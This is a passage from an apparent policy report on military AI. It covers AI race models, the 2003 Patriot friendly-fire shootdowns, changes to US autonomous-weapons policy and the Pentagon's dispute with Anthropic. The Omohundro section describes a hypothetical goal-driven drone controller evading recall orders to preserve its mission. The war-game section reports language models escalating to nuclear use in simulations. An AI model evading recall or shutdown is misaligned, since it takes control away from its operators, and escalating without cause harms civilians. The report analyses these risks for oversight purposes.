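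The paper finds, surprisingly, that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability, 56 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. When a team knows neither capability, cutting safety only slightly raises its chance of winning, and makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. But a team may cut safety if it knows it is weak, or if it is ahead and knows its rival is close behind.

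With these numbers, knowing both teams' capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own. The paper discusses this exception to the claim in its abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other. If enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2, the order reverses, and the risk is 33 per cent with private knowledge and 42 per cent with shared knowledge.

The information in the model is about how strong a rival is, whereas inspectors would check whether the rival had kept a promise to hold back. The model is therefore not an argument against verification as a way out of a race.

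### Where the model fits weapons badly

The model has a single winner, but weapons competitions rarely have one. Russia and Ukraine both have guided drones, and neither won the war by getting them a few months earlier. If coming first brings less advantage, states have less reason to cut safety to get there.

In the model, a disaster also hurts every team equally, but the harm from an autonomous weapon usually falls on whoever is in front of it. An army whose drone attacks its own lorries suffers the loss itself, but it suffers much less if the drone attacks a bus full of civilians on the other side. The model therefore probably underestimates how carefully an army will guard against friendly fire and overestimates how carefully it will guard against killing foreigners.

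The model also assumes that the race happens only once, so it leaves out what armies learn from accidents, though they often learn slowly. It treats safety purely as a disadvantage, although an unreliable weapon is usually a worse weapon. If a test shows that a drone attacks the wrong vehicles, fixing the fault delays the drone but makes it more useful.

The model better fits superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, where one winner and a shared disaster are at least conceivable. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) assumes that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival, and concludes that racing to build it would be self-defeating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. These arguments do not transfer easily to drones, because a faulty drone does not threaten the survival of the state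 that built it.

### Omohundro's argument

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that competition would produce harmful machines even if nobody wanted them. His *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014) starts from military and economic pressure to build autonomous systems quickly.

Much of that pressure is about speed. In *Autonomous systems are imminent* (2013), a post partly drawn from the same paper, Omohundro notes that if a person has to approve each new kind of action, the system can act no faster than the person. He compares this to financial markets, where high-frequency traders gain a huge advantage by acting sooner. In his slides *Positive Artificial Intelligence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2014), he quotes two American military documents to show that armed forces thought the same way. In a 2010 report, the Air Force expected autonomy to bring "significant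 time-domain operational advantages" over enemies who plan at human speed. In a 2011 roadmap for ground robots, the Defense Department set full autonomy as the ultimate goal.

Omohundro then argues that designers will want systems that act approximately rationally, which means choosing whatever action best serves their goal. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, acquires more resources and makes copies of itself, so a rational system will tend to do these things unless its designers very carefully prevent it. Suppose that software controls a group of drones and its only goal is to destroy as many vehicles as possible. A recall order would reduce the number destroyed, so finding a way not to receive the order would serve the software's goal, even if nobody had programmed it to disobey.

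The part about speed has held up well, since jamming and fast targets have pushed both armies in Ukraine towards automation. The part about self-protection applies only to systems that can plan. Terminal guidance software that follows a lorry across a video image cannot work out that a recall order would stop it, let alone avoid the order. The self-protection argument would matter more for command software that assigns targets to a swarm and can plan several steps ahead.

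Omohundro's conclusion is also conditional. He thinks autonomous systems will be harmful unless people design them carefully. An army whose drones ignored recall orders would have a strong reason to be careful, but it might not be careful enough. The US Army had good reasons not to shoot down friendly aircraft, yet a machine much simpler than the ones Omohundro worried about still shot them down.

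### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an anti-missile system for nuclear war. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, where targets were much easier to identify, and in a war in which the Army would accept almost any risk.

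Patriot operates lower down, among all kinds of aircraft, so when the Army fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But people are too slow to intercept a ballistic missile manually, and crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army was nevertheless confident in the system after the war, and Hawley's warnings in 1992 had no effect.

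In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It shot the plane down, killing both crew members. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports, citing the British inquiry, that the battery was operating without its communications suite, which was still in transit. SpaceNews reports that another battery locked on to an American F-16 two days later. The F-16's pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

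After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The following week, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

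An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. In an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he blamed "undisciplined automation". Engineers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators did not learn this in training. People could still intervene in both shootdowns, but they had little reason to doubt the machine, and in the second case the officer did not realise that his order would make it fire.

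American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the campaign, of which nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over the same period, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, so the units shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. That error rate might look excellent in testing, but enemy missiles were so rare compared with friendly aircraft that 18 per cent of engagements still hit the wrong target. Any autonomous weapon that searches for a few enemy vehicles among many others faces the same problem.

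The board blamed the automation and also the identification system, in which friendly aircraft answer a coded radio signal. That system had already performed badly in many exercises. The board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, but it judged the missile defence a "substantial success", with eight of the nine interceptions fairly certain and the ninth probable. It accepted that heavy missile attacks would require the largely automatic design. The Army therefore had self-interested reasons to automate and to limit the automation. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that American commanders barred crews from using fully automatic modes after the shootdowns.

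The Army did correct itself, but only after three deaths and more than a decade after the first near misses. The problem persists. In December 2024, an American warship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, though both pilots survived, as New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* recounts.

### War games with language models

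Escalation is harder to study than friendly fire because there are few real cases, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Armed forces are beginning to use these models for analysis and planning, though nobody proposes letting them launch nuclear weapons. Bad advice from a model could still influence a person's decision.

In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, AI agents ran eight simulated countries. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that all five models tested showed some form of escalation, and that arms races developed even from a neutral start. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the models' escalation followed no predictable pattern.

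In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. There were 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Payne also gave nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 per cent chance of coming out more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened by accident.

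Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, featured in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and strikes only 25 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time in open-ended games, but it used them in every game with a deadline. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule made its already extreme moves more severe.

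The rules explain some of this. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so refusing to make concessions was partly good play. Real leaders who use nuclear weapons suffer consequences that Payne's scoring does not count. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be confident about every finding, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. Even so, the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that testing a model without time pressure is not enough to certify it as cautious.

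A larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, in many versions, and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The models chose a nuclear option between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of the time, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, 1.9 per cent of the time.

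This figure is for a single decision, whereas Payne's 95 per cent is for a whole game. An average game in his tournament had about 31 decisions. If each carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use per game would be 45 per cent. That is still well below Payne's result, but the gap is smaller than the one between 1.9 and 95 per cent. The remaining difference may come from the different models, the scoring, or how each side responded to the other's escalation.

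For a commander, inconsistency may be the more immediate problem. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Part of this inconsistency comes from the set-up, which shuffled the options and used a setting that lets answers vary. But changing the country being advised also changed the answers, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That may reflect sound strategy or prejudice, and the study can't show which because it has no correct answers to compare against.

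The language of a prompt can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models the same nine rounds of a fictional crisis and asked for one decision, varying only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

These results give armed forces a selfish reason to keep a person between a language model and a weapon, because no army would want advice on nuclear war that depended on the language of the briefing. Anthropic similarly says that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

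### Which limits self-interest protects

An army will usually keep a limit if it expects to suffer from removing it. Such limits include functions that recall a drone or abort an attack, systems that identify friendly forces, boundaries that keep a loitering munition away from the army's own trenches, and a good deal of testing. But the army has to know about the danger, and Patriot's operators did not know how often the system misclassified aircraft.

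Control over nuclear weapons is the clearest example. Leaders have obvious reasons not to want a computer to start a nuclear war. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use these weapons.

Even this limit can fail when a state is desperate. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate part of its launch decision, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state that fears nobody will believe its threats could also remove human control on purpose. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automated nuclear threats may have been more credible because they left people less able to back down.

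Self-interest gives weaker protection against accidental escalation between rivals. Both sides would suffer from a war that neither wanted, but each may keep its fast, automated forces because it fears being the only one to slow down. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that past arms control made war less likely by removing this kind of destabilising pressure. Limits on automated escalation may suit such agreements better than a general ban on autonomy, since each side benefits from the other's restraint.

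A supplier's limits have no protection unless the army also wants them. An army may agree with the supplier that a model is too unreliable to choose targets, but that agreement lasts only until the model improves or the army becomes less cautious.

Civilians on the other side are in the worst position. An army that widens its drones' target profile from tanks to utility trucks will probably destroy more enemy vehicles, while refugees in similar trucks suffer most from its mistakes. The army may still hold back if it worries about retaliation, or if an ally threatens to stop supplying weapons. Otherwise, it has little reason apart from law and conscience to keep the narrower profile.

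## How governments change their own rules on autonomous weapons

A government can drop a limit it set on its own weapons without breaking any law. This is easiest to observe in the United States, which publishes its main rule on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Other changes that year affected targeting, the speed of legal reviews, and who buys drones. Most of these changes leave the limits officially in place but speed up a check or move responsibility to another office, which can weaken the limits.

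### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued the directive on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that it was meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, and the 2023 revision has the same purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, points out that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, despite news reports to the contrary.

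The central rule is that a weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgement is a looser standard than control. A commander exercises judgement by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon, even if software then picks every target. "Appropriate" is also loose. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 American paper that calls it a flexible term, and Just Security cites a 2016 American statement that the vagueness was deliberate. Officials could therefore relax the standard without changing its wording.

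Other parts of the Department of Defense directive are more exact. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. A drone whose communications are jammed can't ask, so it would have to stop. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Pentagon must test weapons against an enemy who adapts, then test them again after changes. But the directive requires only "acceptable levels" of risk, and states that this does not mean the lowest possible level.

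The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones. A piloted fibre-optic drone is presumably exempt too, which makes sense because the pilot steers it until impact. Exempting mines is harder to justify if, as the ICRC believes, they are rudimentary autonomous weapons.

### Which weapons need senior approval

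Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

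In the first review, reviewers check whether the design allows for human judgement and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, they require test results, a full legal review, adequate training, and a way to monitor the weapon in service. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not behave as intended.

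Laboratory research and early experiments need neither review. But the directive defines fielding to include any operational use, even of a prototype, so the Pentagon can't skip the second review by calling a weapon experimental.

Four exemptions cover many weapons. The table shows how the directive applies to some examples. "Supervised" means an operator can step in and stop an attack.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
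|---|---|---|
| Drone that dives on a tank its pilot selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed warship against a missile salvo | No | It protects people from a fast or massed attack and fires only at equipment |
| Supervised gun on an uncrewed vehicle that fires at attacking drones | No | It protects a deployed uncrewed vehicle and fires only at equipment |
| The same gun, if it also fires at soldiers | Yes | The exemption covers only equipment |
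| Jammer that chooses which drones to disrupt | No | Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic, and affects only equipment |
| Loitering munition that searches an area for tanks | Yes | No exemption applies |
| The same munition, modified to attack lorries as well | Probably, even if already approved | The new targets may fall outside the earlier approval |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" could cover almost anything in enemy territory. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies, comes near enemy tanks, and opens fire to protect itself. Its gun would not have needed senior approval, because tanks count as equipment even when people are inside.

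The 2023 revision also extended the exemption for defending bases to networked weapons that are not located at the base. The exemption applies only to supervised weapons, which the directive defines as weapons whose operators can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. Breaking Defense concluded that a networked weapon could still fire under the exemption if the network failed and nobody was on site, but that reading seems too permissive given the definition.

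The revision removed the review requirement for some weapons and made reviews easier to carry out for others. The 2012 version had not explained how to start a review. The new version added a flowchart and a working group to advise the reviewers. Mary Wareham, who helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the new version was "not a policy of self-restraint".

### Reviews and waivers out of public view

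In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. Either no weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. By 2023 the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, 2023), so outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the officials who conduct the reviews asks. Senior officials then do not have to approve the weapon or check that its developers have met the other requirements. The text leaves in place the human judgement standard, the testing requirements and a separate duty to conduct a legal review.

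Congress has added some oversight, though none of it guarantees that the public will be told. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver, and tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive. It must also report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

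The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon already had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, so the change is from ten years to one, although CSIS describes this as the first fixed revision cycle for the directive. Yearly reviews could tighten or loosen the rules, and could result in a weapon receiving its first approval under one version and its second under another.

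No updated directive seems to have appeared by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, though it would still have had to tell the defence committees. Until a new text appears, outsiders cannot judge whether the update removes a limit, and the 2023 version remains the best guide.

The memorandum itself removes one kind of limit. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. If a supplier could remotely switch off a drone's targeting software because it objected to a mission, the Pentagon would have to remove that ability.

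As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors. An agency can keep using such a company for up to a year under a waiver, but the agency's head must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, connects the ban on "kill switches" to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He argues that the ban settles who controls a deployed system, but not who decides what the system may lawfully do. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change,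 but doubts whether people will trust this White House to put the memorandum's language on accountability into practice.

The memorandum still requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but it uses "controllable" to mean that commanders can monitor and correct a system, which is a fairly weak form of human control. An operator who watches a swarm choose its own targets and can call it back after a mistake would arguably meet this requirement. The 2023 directive's limits on time and area are stricter, so the strength of human control will depend largely on whether the update keeps them.

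### Gallego's objections and the Pentagon's replies

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also worried that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy who knew this could try to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident.

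These arguments mostly appeal to military self-interest, which may be why he thought they would persuade Hegseth. In six questions, he asked, among other things, how the update would prevent friendly fire, whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory, and who was responsible for reducing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* first reported the letter.

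The following week, Gallego told a reporter that he had not yet heard from Hegseth's office. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he also objected that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. A defence official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that under Directive 3000.09 an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

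The directive contains no such rule, and much of it explains how to get approval for weapons that work without an operator in the loop. The Pentagon also told Bloomberg News that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That may be true of its newer AI software, but Patriot in automatic mode does both. Neither reply addressed Gallego's questions about testing, allies or civilian harm.

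Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update because he trusts the military to put reliability first. The Patriot shootdowns partly support his view, since the Army did want a reliable system, but they also show how long it can take to get one.

Congress could make the existing checks harder to remove. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting its own policy. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would also require weapons to let operators supervise and stop them, and to record how they selected targets. The bill would require the Pentagon to log failures and near misses, and would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

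NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't define human judgement. The bill's list of stop functions and records goes further than the directive in places, but it mostly describes equipment rather than what a commander has to know or decide. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the House version left more to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

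### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

American targeting doctrine sets out how the armed forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it, and the newest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg News obtained the revision and reported on it in June.

The document's chapter on the future discusses systems in which AI initiates actions. The document says that in current practice a human initiates them, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. An appendix warns that automation does not replace human thinking. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. The Joint Staff said the revision process took several years.

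The doctrine therefore leaves the current limit in place, but it shows officers which way the Pentagon expects to go, and this may influence what they ask engineers to build. The document says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that the armed forces need "unambiguous ethical guidelines" to deal with them, but it doesn't supply any.

### Faster reviews for counter-drone weapons

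Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 mainly speeds up checks. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a copy of the Pentagon's announcement, presents the ten-day deadline for legal reviews as a general rule, not an absolute one. The memo doesn't change the rules for using these weapons or authorise anyone to break the law.

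Several of the changes remove duplicated work. A service can't repeat a safety review of the same weapon for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Reviewers must use relevant test results and approvals from other parts of the government. Equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, no longer needs an extensive legal review. These changes seem unlikely to make a weapon more dangerous, provided that reviewers are right about which uses are alike.

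The rules on delay are more worrying. Reviewers must treat any delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). ExecutiveGov adds that a refusal requires a signed explanation to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. If an authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's front office. Officials can also grant interim approval before the paperwork is finished if tests indicate low or manageable risk.

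Hegseth's corrected counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The correction is mostly administrative. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser rather than through a deputy general counsel.

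Delay can be dangerous when drones are flying over a base. But a lawyer who needs a third week to understand a machine-learning system now has to weigh taking that week against having the delay recorded as a risk. Refusing a weapon creates more work and draws more attention than approving it.

Hegseth wants legal and safety reviews done faster, which matters more because Directive 3000.09 exempts some weapons from senior review. A supervised weapon that defends an occupied base by shooting down drones usually needs no senior review, and neither does a jammer. Legal and safety reviews are therefore among the main checks left before such a weapon enters service. Shooting down drones is one of the safer uses of autonomy, so the risk of faster reviews may be acceptable in most cases. It would be harder to accept if the Pentagon applied the same deadlines to weapons that hunt for vehicles.

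### Too few people to do the checking

A rule can also become less effective if nobody has time to apply it. On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the GAO surveyed ten officials about ten projects, out of more than 300 at the Pentagon. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

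The survey covered only ten projects, some at an early stage. They included tools for surveillance and tactical decisions as well as for identifying targets, so the survey doesn't show how often autonomous weapons break the rules. The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not binding instructions. The staffing figures are stronger evidence than the survey. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had authority to hire ten people in 2023, but it had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

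Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's operational testing office oversees the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and approves the test plans for major programmes. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If too few testers remain to enforce the directive's testing requirements, the directive could protect people less even if those requirements stay the same.

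### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be led by a four-star officer and provide drones and robots to the whole American military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the last new command of this kind was Space Command in 2019. The team preparing the new command is called Project Agincourt, after the battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army.

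The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the legislation.

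Sources disagree about whether the command needs new legislation. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise it. National Law Review argues that the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress, as Trump did with Space Command, though the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need a new statute. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would authorise a similar command.

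So far this is mostly a reorganisation that doesn't change what a drone may attack or who must approve it. The plan is to connect robotics companies directly with military units and base the Pentagon's purchases on results. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders as saying that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems expand. Testing weapons with the people who will use them could expose faults that a laboratory misses. But if a weapon misidentifies civilians, the military should find out before using it in combat, which is why the directive requires senior approval before fielding.

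The command could later weaken checks if it gains control over them. According to National Law Review, the Senate's version of the command would have authority over operational testing. An organisation meant to get autonomous weapons into service quickly would then help decide whether they are ready. Keeping the final test with an independent office would avoid this conflict, if that office still has enough staff.

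### Britain, China and Russia

Other governments reveal less about how they approve autonomous weapons. In June 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence set out a policy that opposed weapons operating without meaningful human involvement, but held that the right kind of involvement depends on context. An operator might supervise a weapon live or set its limits in advance. In practice this is close to the American standard, because it can allow software to pick a target within limits a person has chosen.

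The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that Britain may let AI choose targets. If the report is right, British practice could change greatly without contradicting the 2022 policy. The importance of the change would depend mainly on whether British commanders still have to limit the area, the duration and the types of target.

China's December 2021 position paper on military AI called for people to interact with weapons throughout their life cycle and held humans ultimately liable for what the weapons do. But it addressed governments in general and did not specify which Chinese officials must approve a weapon, or when. Russia holds that each state should choose its own forms of human control, which leaves its armed forces free to loosen their limits without telling anyone.

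NSPM-11 asserts that America's competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but cites no evidence. Russia's use of the V2U drone gives the claim some support, if Ukrainian intelligence is right about it. American officials have said they may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do. Russia and China publish so little on the subject that American officials could decide this has already happened, and outsiders would be unable to check.

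## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest test so far of whether a supplier can limit how a military uses AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused two uses, one of them lethal autonomous warfare, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of defence work. One federal court struck down that designation, but another upheld a parallel one under a different law. Anthropic has kept its limits, but they cover only Claude, and the Pentagon can buy other models.

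### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By then the company had received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

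Military users got a version of Claude called Claude Gov, with looser terms than the public one. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what military users typed. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

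In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which extended the demand beyond Anthropic.

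Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

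Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Formal designations under two laws followed, dated 3 March. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*, no American company had ever been publicly designated this way.

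On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's argument about weapons rests mainly on reliability. Language models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said this judgment came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations.

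His argument about surveillance was partly one of principle, because he thought AI made it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. A more reliable model would weaken his objection about weapons but would not remove this one. But Anthropic told the court that both limits were essential to its founding purpose, so it might not drop the limit on weapons as soon as Claude improved.

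The reliability argument is plausible. Jensen and colleagues found that language models gave inconsistent advice in simulated crises, though advising a government is a different task from distinguishing a tank from a lorry. Anthropic based its view on its own training and testing, but Lin's order reports no error rates for target selection. A maker also knows its product's faults better than anyone else, and Anthropic was giving up revenue by pointing them out.

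### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's first argument is that a supplier should not control military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

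This argument has some merit, since Amodei was not elected. But "lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons because the main restriction, Directive 3000.09, is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", it would have left the Pentagon to decide what limits applied.

The second argument is that commanders must know a tool will work. In a memo on 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. This was wrong, because once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it. The government's lawyers eventually dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a fault in a future version.

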